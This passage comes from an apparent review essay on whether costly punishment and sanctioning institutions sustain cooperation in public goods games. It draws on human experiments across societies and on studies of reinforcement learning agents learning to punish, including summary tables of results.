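With g = 0.7, r = 3, c = 1 and n = 5, the share of opportunists, x*, is about 0.77, as in Schoenmakers and colleagues' model. The other 23% of agents support the fund. A group has no fund only if all five members are opportunists, which happens with probability 0.77⁵, or about 27%. The other 73% of groups have a fund and full cooperation.

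The equilibrium is stable because each strategy does better when it is rarer. If opportunists exceed 77%, more of them end up in groups without a fund, so supporters earn more and spread. Below 77%, opportunists find a fund more often and earn more than supporters.

The formula gives the following results for other fees and group sizes.

| Fee | Group size | Supporters | Groups with a fund | Average payoff |
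|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 44% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 23% | 73% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 18% | 63% | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 11% | 69% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 5% | 67% | 1.3 |

Larger groups need a smaller share of supporters only because the model assumes one agent can finance a fund for a group of any size.

Other strategies can't invade the mixture. Agents that contribute even without a fund lose their contribution in groups of opportunists. Agents that defect despite a fund save 1 but lose at least 1.5. A supporter of the antisocial fund earns at most 3 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.3 that residents earn.

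Drift, which removes peer punishers when everyone cooperates, does little damage here. At any given time, about a quarter of groups have no fund, so selection keeps acting against agents that would contribute without one. Drift can still change how agents would respond to situations that never arise, such as an encounter with the antisocial fund. In the simulations, strategies that differed only in these unused responses replaced one another without changing how the population behaved.

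Requiring more supporters does not remove the benefit. If a fund needs at least two, the share of supporters rises from 23% to 43%, and the share of groups with a fund falls only from 73% to 72%.

Other assumptions are harder to relax. Every agent must know which funds exist before it acts, and each fund must impose the fines it announces. If a fund could take the fee and then fail to fine anyone, agents could no longer rely on its presence as a reason to contribute. García and Traulsen leave out such failures, including corruption. The formula also assumes a large population. It still matched the simulations with only 50 agents because selection was strong, so small differences in payoff kept chance from disrupting the mixture.

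## Does punishment raise cooperation among people, and does it pay?

In most experiments with people, the option to punish raises contributions. It often also lowers earnings, because punishing takes tokens from both the punisher and the target. Payoff-driven selection acts on what agents earn, so a rise in contributions alone does not show that selection would favour punishment.

### Fixed and reshuffled groups

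In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play the four-player game from the first section for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in one group throughout, while the rest joined a newly drawn group every round. Each punishment point took 10% off the target's earnings for the round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points became more expensive.

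| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 19% | 58% |
| Fixed | 38% | 85% |

The further a player's contribution fell below the group's average, the more heavily the others punished that player.

In a fixed group, a punisher may profit later if a free rider starts to contribute. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up in 2002 ruled this out by ensuring that none of its 240 students ever met the same person twice. Sigmund (2007) points out that a punisher who reforms a free rider under these conditions benefits only other people. The students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Around 80% of them punished someone at least once, according to Burton's plan for a later study (*Ethics Submission*, 2019). By the last round with punishment, about three quarters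 of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens. In the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

It is less clear how punishment raises contributions. Players who give more after a fine may be reacting to the fine or matching their group-mates' higher contributions. The review article *Punishment: one tool, many uses* notes that several well-known studies, including Fehr and Gächter's, did not separate these explanations.

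### How long punishment takes to pay off

In the worked game from the first section, three contributors each spend 3 tokens to punish one free rider, which reduces the group's total for that round from 116 tokens to 80. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 128 tokens a round, 12 more than if the free riding had continued, so it recovers the 36 lost tokens in three rounds. If the whole group would otherwise have stopped contributing, the gain is 48 tokens a round, and the group recovers the loss in one round.

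In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether the effect of punishment depends on how long a game lasts. Fixed groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, and in some groups players could pay a fee of 1 to fine another player 3. Players who could punish earned no more than those who could not in the 10-round games, but much more in the 50-round games. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that once free riders learn that punishers are present, the threat is enough and punishment is rarely needed. But average earnings dropped sharply in the last round, Discover reported. With no rounds left, players could free ride or punish without facing consequences.

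*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a similar pattern in another long experiment. Groups that could punish earned less than other groups in the early rounds. Their earnings rose steadily after that, while earnings in groups with no sanctions showed no trend.

A much larger experiment suggests that time alone is often not enough. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. A unit of punishment cost 1 to 4 coins, and each coin spent took 1 to 4 from the target. Every game with punishment had a counterpart without it.

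On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give. Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across games on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. Punishment lowered earnings on this scale from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave of games under new conditions, it lowered earnings less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Punishment had little room to help because players already contributed 73% without it.

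The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, from a 44% fall in earnings to a 43% rise, depending on the conditions. The best predictor was whether players could chat, which made punishment more beneficial. Longer games made it more beneficial only if players could chat, and did so less if players could see each other's earnings. The ratio of fine to fee, which matters a great deal in evolutionary models, barely improved the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results, and none did better than the statistical model.

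The finding on game length is hard to reconcile with the 50-round experiment, in which punishment paid off without chat. Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted at most 30 rounds and often had much larger groups, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

The usual experimental rules may also lead to overstated benefits of punishment, because players receive a fresh endowment each round regardless of their earlier losses. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who beat a band member for shirking. The fight leaves both sides weaker for the next day's hunt, so everyone may eat less and grow weaker still. Punishment tends to be heaviest in the early rounds, and the lasting effects of those losses could cancel the benefit of interacting over many rounds. AI agents that depend on their accumulated earnings, like those that could go bankrupt in Pilgrim and colleagues'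 market, would face the same problem.

Groups may also have cheaper ways than punishment to sustain cooperation. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could sustain high contributions over many rounds without punishment. *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* reports experiments in a foraging society where both punishment and concern for reputation raised cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when reputation alone was at stake.

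Punishment can even raise contributions to a project that loses money. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) changed the public goods game so that each contribution left both the giver and the group worse off. Players who could punish contributed more than those who could not, which lowered the group's earnings. This experimental result is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise anything.

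### Who earns the most

Punishment can raise a group's earnings even when its punishers earn less than their group-mates. When a fined free rider starts to contribute, group-mates who did not punish gain as much as the punishers but spent no tokens on punishing. The 50-round result therefore favours punishment if selection replaces whole groups, but not if selection compares members of the same group.

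In 2008, Anna Dreber and colleagues had 104 people in Boston play repeated two-person games. In each round, players could defect or cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 or 3. In some games they could also punish by paying 1 to make the other player lose 4. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to about half when cooperating gave the other player 2, and from 43% to about 60% when it gave 3. It did not raise average earnings, and the players who earned the most punished the least.

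According to National Geographic's *Winners don't punish*, the highest earners responded to a defection by defecting in return, while the lowest earners punished. Part of this difference could reflect bad luck, since players who met more defectors would have earned less and had more reason to punish. But Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also found little use for punishment in a two-person game. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made defectors more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate.

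These results only partly apply to larger groups. With two players, defecting in return hurts only the player who defected first. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing also hurts the other contributors, who may then stop as well. A fine hurts only its target, so in groups it has an advantage over defecting in return that it doesn't have in pairs.

### Retaliation

Most of the public goods experiments above gave the targets of punishment no direct way to retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008) extended Fehr and Gächter's ten-round game with a stage in which players saw who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return. About a quarter of punishments provoked retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down.

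Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the 50-round result depends on a similar restriction on how players could punish. In their own long experiment, punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate, but there was no evidence of an increase when they could.

In the terms of the evolutionary models, retaliation raises the punisher's fee. If a punisher spends 3 tokens and the target then spends 1 to make the punisher lose 3 more, the punisher ends up 6 tokens behind a contributor who neither punished nor was punished.

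### Antisocial punishment across societies

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether the benefits of punishment hold in different societies by running the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. To punish, a player paid a fee of 1 to fine another member 3. The students were of similar age and background, so age and class probably explain little of the difference between cities.

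In this game, each token contributed raises the group's earnings by a net 0.6 tokens, and each token spent on punishment lowers them by 4. The last column of the table uses these figures to estimate how much punishment spending per player per round would cancel the gain from higher contributions.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Break-even spending on punishment |
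|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | none |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | none |

Contributions rose with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of them. They did not change significantly in the other five. National Geographic reports that average earnings were lower with punishment in 13 of the 16 cities, and that the gains in the other three may not have been statistically significant.

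Players punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in every city. The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, which in some was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Punishing low contributors also did less to raise their later contributions in those cities, perhaps because they could still be punished if they contributed more.

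Revenge seems to explain part of antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Players who received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, and this effect was highly significant in seven cities. Rand and Nowak's model offers a different explanation, in which punishing contributors protects other strategies from them.

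Herrmann and colleagues compared the results with national surveys of how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. In countries where people condemn these acts more strongly, students punished free riders more and contributors less. Antisocial punishment was also lower in countries with a stronger rule of law. These correlations across only 16 groups of students cannot show that civic norms or courts cause the difference.

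### Unreliable fines

Antisocial punishment can also vary with the rules of the game. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) recruited 320 people from 41 countries to play 20 paid rounds online in groups of four. Each player received 10 tokens a round, and the game doubled contributions and divided them equally. In the control condition, a token spent on punishment always took 3 from the target. In the others, the amount was random but averaged 3, varying between 2 and 4 with low noise, 1 and 5 with medium noise, and 0 and 6 with high noise.

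| | Reliable fines | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Players who contributed at least 8 of 10 tokens | 62% | 31% |
| Chance that a player punished someone in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Average spending on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Average spending on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Average earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |

Players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, so confusion about who had contributed did not cause these changes. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that erratic fines seem unfair and provoke spite, which leads to more punishment. Even the low-noise condition reduced the share of high contributors to 35%.

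Each player would have kept 10 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished. With reliable fines, players earned little more than that, because punishment used up nearly all the gain from cooperation. With high noise, they earned far less. Every condition allowed punishment, so the experiment does not show how much people would have contributed without it.

### Are contributors and punishers the same people?

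Many evolutionary models, including the 2003 simulation of competition between groups, assume that every punisher also contributes. Ordinary experiments cannot test this assumption well because players who punish can also be punished, so they may contribute out of fear.

In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, Burton-Chellew and Guerin (2021) had 420 participants play in groups of four, where one player could punish the others without fear of being punished. The other three could punish only each other. Participants played five rounds, each with new people.

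On average, the immune players learned to stop contributing, even though the people around them contributed a lot. Many still punished others, which Burton-Chellew and Guerin call hypocritical. People can therefore punish without contributing when the rules allow it. In the worked game, an immune free rider among three contributors earns 44 tokens while each contributor earns 24, so it could spend up to 19 tokens on punishing them and still earn more. Selection would favour agents in this position whether or not their fines helped the group.

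### From earnings to selection

Participants in these experiments are not removed when they earn too little, and except in a few experiments designed for the purpose, they do not see and copy the strategies of higher earners. They also arrive with habits and expectations. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, students' contributions already differed between cities in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined, so ten rounds in the laboratory did not create that difference. Students in the cities with lower first-round contributions later spent more on antisocial punishment.

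Researchers disagree about where the willingness to punish strangers comes from. People may be following habits that serve them well in everyday life, where they often meet again, and failing to adjust to a one-off game. Fehr and Henrich argue against this and regard the behavior as an adaptation. In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, players contributed less in reshuffled groups than in fixed ones, so they at least noticed the difference. Whichever explanation is right, punishers were common from the start, so these experiments cannot show whether punishment would spread if punishers were rare at first.

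Earnings from the experiments can still indicate which strategy selection would favor. In the control condition of the experiment with unreliable fines, a player who never punished would have earned 1.95 tokens a round more than one who punished an average amount, if others treated both the same. Under the imitation rule from the first section, with a strength of 0.1, the punisher would switch to never punishing with a probability of 0.55 when the two compared earnings. This bias against punishing is slight, but it recurs at every comparison as long as there is someone to punish.

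The 50-round experiment is the best evidence that punishment can pay, but it provides little evidence about whether punishment would persist under selection. Punishment paid off there because players seldom had to use it after the early rounds. The people who had punished free riders were still in the group, so the threat remained. In a population whose members copy higher earners, drift could remove the punishers while punishment is rarely used.

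## Do people who can choose or copy end up with sanctioning institutions?

Most experiments in the previous section assigned people to a game with or without punishment. In other experiments, people choose between such games after seeing what each one pays, or see how well other players did and can copy them. These designs are closer to payoff-driven selection, but their results conflict. People who choose between institutions usually end up with sanctions, while people who copy successful individuals tend to cooperate less.

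### Moving to the group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran the best-known experiment on this choice in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). They divided 84 people into seven populations of 12, which played for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each person chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members could put up to 20 tokens into their group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either added one to another member's payoff or took three away.

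Players earned 40 tokens a round if nobody in their group contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions. After each round they saw an anonymous, randomly ordered list of what every player in both groups had contributed and earned, so they couldn't track anyone from round to round.

Only 37% of people chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned 39.2 tokens on average, compared with 44.3 in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

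The group with sanctions earned less at first because its members punished free riders heavily. It earned about 6 tokens less per person per round than the other group before round 5, and about 6 more after it. If a developer had selected agents after each of the first few rounds by copying from the higher-earning group, the group without sanctions would have grown, and the other might have emptied before its earnings rose.

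*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, using the original software and instructions. The table compares its results with those from 2006.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
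|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all the success criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Warsaw and Oxford, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Oxford had the smallest difference and the least migration, which fits the idea that earnings drive migration.

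The initial reluctance did not replicate. In every laboratory, more than half of the players chose sanctions in the first round, even though those players earned less at first. Even in the 2006 experiment, the group with sanctions began with more than a third of the population. These experiments therefore show that sanctions can attract people once a sizeable minority has adopted them, but they do not test whether sanctions can spread when only a few people have.

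Members could take tokens from anyone in their group, so this design allowed antisocial punishment, which many evolutionary models exclude. The group with sanctions still succeeded, but Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against assuming the same result in places with different cultural traditions. None of their laboratories was in a city like Muscat, where the option to punish did not raise contributions in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment.

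Players in the 2006 experiment could reward each other as well as punish. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, tested the two separately. Some people chose between no sanctions and punishment only, and others chose between no sanctions and rewards only. The group with punishment did as well as the 2006 group, which had both. In the group with rewards, cooperation started fairly high but fell to a low level. Contributors mostly rewarded other contributors, so free riders had little reason to change.

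In another of Gürerk's experiments, a team leader chose between rewarding and punishing teammates. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. Cooperation broke down completely under leaders who used rewards, while contributions stayed high under those who used punishment.

### Choosing a punishment fund

Gürerk and colleagues offered only peer sanctions. Zhang and colleagues added a punishment fund to test the prediction, from Sigmund and colleagues' model, that a fund would prevail only if it also fined those who did not pay for it. They recruited 238 first-year students in Vienna and divided them into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. In each round, every student chose one of four options:

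- a Mutual Aid game without punishment
- the same game with peer punishment
- the same game with a punishment fund
- staying out, for a payment of 0.5 units

In all three games, a contribution of 1 unit became 3 units for the other participants to share. A peer punisher paid 0.5 units for each free rider, and each free rider lost 1 unit for every punisher. Supporters of the fund paid 0.5 units in advance, and each offender lost 1 unit for every supporter. Nine groups had a lenient fund, and the other nine had a strict one, which also fined contributors who had not paid into the fund. If everyone cooperated, each player gained 2 units with peer punishment and 1.5 with the fund.

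| | Lenient fund | Strict fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Choices within the fund game to pay the fee | 5% | 99% |
| Choices to contribute to the public good, all rounds | 49% | 88% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
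| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Zhang and colleagues counted a group as settled if a majority chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds. Six groups with a lenient fund never settled, and contributions in that half of the experiment fell from about three quarters of choices in the first round to about a third by the end. Students started with similar preferences in both halves, so the difference came from what they experienced while playing.

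Peer punishment declined slowly in both halves, but with the strict fund on offer it lasted better than the model predicted. Few of the students who chose it punished anyone. With the strict fund on offer, only 9% of choices in the peer punishment game were to punish, which was enough to keep free riding there down to 16%. Students who punished gained an average of 0.78 units a round, compared with 1.77 for those who contributed without punishing. With the lenient fund on offer, the figures were 1.10 and 1.64, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

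Average earnings do not explain why the strict fund won. Across the nine groups, students gained 1.46 units a round in the fund game and 1.49 in the peer punishment game. These averages could hide differences between groups, since students may have earned less under peer punishment in the six groups that abandoned it. They also combine punishers with students who left the punishing to others. A student willing to pay for enforcement gained 0.78 as a peer punisher and 1.49 as a fund supporter, so the fund was a much better choice for the students peer punishment depended on.

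After each round, students saw how many people in their group had used each strategy and what it had earned, and had 15 seconds to choose their next game. Of the switches they made, 71% were to a strategy that had just earned more than their own, and 60% were to the one that had earned the most. Some of this would happen by chance, because a student who leaves a poor strategy will often choose a better one. Still, Zhang and colleagues classed 79% of students as social learners, meaning that at least 90% of each student's choices were consistent with switching to a more profitable strategy or keeping the most profitable one.

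The design favoured enforcement. Only contributors could punish, and they could punish only free riders, so antisocial punishment was impossible. Students could not retaliate against punishers or bribe the fund. They had also played 25 practice rounds, and about a third of them chose the fund from the start, so this experiment, too, doesn't test whether a fund can spread when few people choose it at first. It does show that people guided largely by earnings can create a fund without discussing it, provided the rules fine those who don't pay.

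### Paying for the police

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students who disliked the fund could play a different game. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, instead kept players together in groups of five. In each round, players could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a public goods game and choose whether to put €0.50 into a pot that was multiplied by 3.1. Six groups could use peer punishment, six could pay into a punishment fund, and eight could do both. The instructions called the fund "police". Punishing one person directly cost €0.50, as did supporting the fund. Each direct punishment, or each supporter of the fund, took €1 from an offender.

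For ten rounds, players could punish only free riders. For the next 15, they could also punish contributors who did not punish. The change made no significant difference in groups with only peer punishment, but where a fund was available, many more players paid for it. In the groups with both options, a majority supported the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

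Earnings in the groups that had only the strict fund fell by about a third, to about €0.51 per player per round. That was only slightly more than the €0.40 players could have earned by staying out of the joint project, and well below the €1.05 they would have earned if everyone had contributed and nobody had paid for punishment. Traulsen and colleagues note that these players would have gained by returning to peer punishment.

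The title overstates what players preferred. If four group members pay for a strict fund, the fifth must pay the €0.50 fee, lose €4 in fines or leave the game. Paying therefore makes sense even for someone who wishes the fund did not exist. Zhang and colleagues' result is better evidence of a preference, because their students could avoid the fines at any time by choosing another game.

Funds that don't fine non-payers also did poorly in two other experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, one by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran and the other by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran. Peer punishment did remarkably well in both.

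### Copying successful people

Choosing an institution is different from copying another person. In 2017, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West tested how several kinds of information about other players affected contributions in public goods games. The information never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how the most successful players behaved, because they preferred to copy those players, who contributed less than others.

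The same would happen in the worked game from the first section, where the highest earner in a mixed group is the free rider.

The 2017 result also weakens one proposed solution to the second-order free-rider problem. Henrich and Boyd's model stabilises punishment by having agents give some weight to copying the most common behavior, but people in the experiment preferred to copy success. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evidence, questions the same assumption more broadly, arguing that a habit of copying others with little regard for one's own payoffs would probably have given way over time to more sophisticated ways of learning. However, the model needs only a slight tendency to conform, which people who prefer to copy success could still have.

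Burton-Chellew and D'Amico then examined punishment directly in 2021, running five versions of an experiment with 436 people in Lausanne, none of whom had taken part in an earlier experiment with punishment. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Social learning disfavors the cultural evolution of altruistic punishment*, and it is what one would expect from the second-order free-rider problem. However, *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes that earlier experiments found some evidence that cooperation and punishment can spread through social learning.

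In one such case, a further experiment by Gürerk, people could choose between a group with punishment and a group without it. Those who were first told how earlier players had fared were significantly less reluctant to join the group with punishment than those who were not. They also reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. Gürerk reported the same conclusion in a 2013 paper, *Social learning increases the acceptance and the efficiency of punishment institutions in social dilemmas*.

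The two papers needn't contradict each other, though their titles are nearly opposite. Burton-Chellew and D'Amico asked whether a costly habit spreads when people learn from others, while Gürerk's players learned that a group with punishment would do better in the long run than one without it.

### Passing punishment on to newcomers

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) studied whether punishment survives when the people in a group are repeatedly replaced. Each generation had ten students, who played ten rounds. They could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the game doubled the total and divided it equally among all ten. They also exchanged anonymous messages. In the first experiment, each generation left written advice for the next. In the second, some students returned to play with newcomers.

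Students decided whether to punish when they decided how much to contribute, so those who chose to punish paid the fee even if nobody free rode. Anyone who contributed too little lost 10 cents for each student who had chosen to punish. This works like a lenient fund, since punishers pay in advance and students who don't pay aren't fined for it, although Baum and Richerson describe it as cooperative punishment.

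A student who contributed nothing while the other nine each gave 50 cents gained 90 cents, 40 more than by contributing, so four punishers were enough to cancel the advantage. The fee varied between series of generations, and the next table gives the average number of punishers in the last three generations.

| Fee per round | Punishers out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
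| 5 cents | 2.6 |

In all four series with a fee of 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell to a low level, then recovered and settled close to the four needed to make free riding pointless. This happened even in two series that began with a strong push towards punishing, one through advice and the other through two generations in which punishing was free. With a fee of 2 or 5 cents, punishment sometimes rose for a few generations but never clearly became established.

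In the first experiment, the group earned more in both series with a 1-cent fee than in the series with free punishment, where students punished so heavily that the fines reduced its total earnings. In every series, the group earned less than it could have if everyone had contributed fully and exactly four students had punished.

Payoff-driven selection is a poor explanation for the recovery at 1 cent. People who contributed nothing when few others were punishing still earned slightly more than anyone else, and Baum and Richerson acknowledge that this could eventually erode cooperation within groups. But newcomers did not see a list of individual earnings and learned mainly from advice and messages, in which contributors had good reason to recommend punishment. When two experienced students advocated punishing, the share of newcomers who punished rose from 14% to 38%, while one advocate made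 no difference.

A student who punished in all ten rounds of the 1-cent version gave up only 10 cents, compared with a gain of $5 if everyone contributed. Talk could easily outweigh such a small loss. But if an operator ranks agents by exact earnings and copies the top ones, even a 10-cent difference could decide which agents survive.

The pattern rests on few series, and Baum and Richerson relied on repetition instead of significance tests. Only one series had free punishment, and one of the four with a 1-cent fee stopped after seven generations because too few students were coming to campus. The finding that punishment did not clearly take hold at fees above 1 cent may also depend on the fine and group size used.

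### Two comparisons in the same game

Copying individuals and comparing institutions can favour opposite outcomes even when both are based on the same earnings. Suppose six of the 12 players in Gürerk and colleagues' game choose the group with sanctions and six choose the group without. Nobody in the group without sanctions contributes, so its members earn 40 each. In the group with sanctions, five members contribute all 20 tokens and one contributes nothing. Two of the contributors each spend 4 tokens to punish the free rider, who loses 24.

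| Player | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Contributor who does not punish | 46.7 |
| Contributor who punishes | 42.7 |
| Free rider who is punished | 42.7 |
| Average with sanctions | 44.7 |
| Member of the group without sanctions | 40 |

In the group with sanctions, members who contribute without punishing earn 4 tokens more than punishers. Under the imitation rule with a strength of 0.1, a punisher who compares these payoffs would stop punishing with a probability of 0.60. Members of this group also earn 4.7 tokens more on average than members of the group without sanctions, so an outsider who compares the averages would join with a probability of 0.61. The group with sanctions can therefore attract newcomers while its members learn to stop punishing.

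These comparisons act at different levels of selection. When people copy individuals in their own group, the behavior that earns the most spreads, even if that means leaving the punishing to others. When they compare institutions instead, they favor the rules that give members the highest average earnings, and the punishers' lower earnings reduce that average only slightly. Comparing institutions is possible only if some people can see beyond their own group.

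Gürerk made a similar objection to the argument that sanctions prevail simply because groups that use them earn more. That argument doesn't explain why anyone would give up earnings to punish, and new arrivals attracted by high earnings may not punish. In the 2006 experiment, the minority who punished was large enough to discipline the newcomers, and most newcomers began contributing. This shows that an institution can spread without its punishers becoming more common. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' students joined the peer punishment game and left the punishing to a few others.

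The strict fund largely removes this conflict between the two comparisons. Once most members pay the fee, the fines leave anyone who skips it worse off than the rest, so a student who copies the group's highest earner learns to pay. With a lenient fund, copying the highest earner would drain the fund.

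## Do reinforcement learning agents learn to punish?

In experiments so far, reinforcement learning agents have mostly failed to learn to punish rule breakers when punishing lowers their own reward. They readily learn to punish when the experimenter rewards them for it.

The students in the last section could see what others earned and copy them. A reinforcement learning agent normally learns only from its own reward, and this can favour punishment. In the worked game from the first section, if punishment makes a free rider start contributing 20 tokens, every other member earns 8 tokens more a round. Members who leave the punishing to others still earn more than the punisher, but punishing can be reinforced as long as the punisher earns more than it did before.

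The difficulty lies in discovering the gain. To deter the free rider alone, a contributor must spend 5 tokens a round, because the fine of 15 then exceeds the 12 tokens saved by free riding. Learning algorithms also usually discount later rewards. Suppose each round's delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and the free rider gives in after k rounds of fines. The punisher's discounted gain is then

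80 × 0.9ᵏ − 50 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This is positive only if the free rider gives in within nine rounds, and agents that start from random behavior often need thousands of rounds to change.

Training also tends to miss the delayed benefits of punishing. Most algorithms divide experience into episodes and credit an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode. If a fine changes the target's behavior a few hundred episodes later, the punisher's algorithm can't credit the fine for the change. An agent can also learn to leave punishment to group-mates who already punish.

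### Punishing by a fixed rule

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave several existing algorithms a punishing action and trained them in four games. In one, the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. Agents using a standard algorithm and agents with a separate punishing network trained on the group's total reward kept taking each other's coins and never learned to punish effectively. LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how other agents learn, reduced the taking but did not end it.

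Tang and colleagues' own method led to cooperation in all four games. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would harm it most. It then fines harmful actions in proportion to the predicted harm, and fines an agent less often if earlier fines have not reduced its defections. In the four games, a fine lowers the punisher's reward as much as the target's, and nobody compensates the punisher. But a formula determines whether an agent punishes, and learning changes only the agent's other actions.

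Their analysis of the public goods game shows why this matters. Let e be the endowment, r the multiplier, n the group size and δ the fine from each group-mate. An agent loses the same expected amount by punishing others whether or not it contributes, so this amount cancels out when the agent compares the two actions. Contributing pays better when

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0

With n = 5, e = 1 and r = 3, any fine above 0.1 is enough. In the simulations, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when imposing it lowered the punisher's reward by 1.4, a loss that would have given an agent good reason to stop punishing if it could.

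A copy without the punishing formula would be a second-order free rider and earn more than the others, so selection could remove a rule that learning cannot change. Tang and colleagues measured success by game rewards alone, excluding fees and fines. Excluding them probably makes little difference once agents cooperate and fines are rare, but it could make a large difference early in training.

### Paying agents to enforce a taboo

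Other experiments let agents learn whether to punish, but reward them for doing it correctly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) places eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, in a field with 24 colours of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of any berry it eats drops to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which colour caused the harm.

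Agents can fire a beam that lowers their own reward by 20 and the target's by 35. In one condition, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and the environment marks any agent that eats it by changing the colour other agents see. An agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, a net gain of 15, but it receives nothing for hitting an unmarked one. Firing therefore raises an agent's reward on average only if more than 20/35 (about 57%) of the agents it hits are marked.

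One condition has no taboo, another has only the useful taboo, and the third adds a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry.

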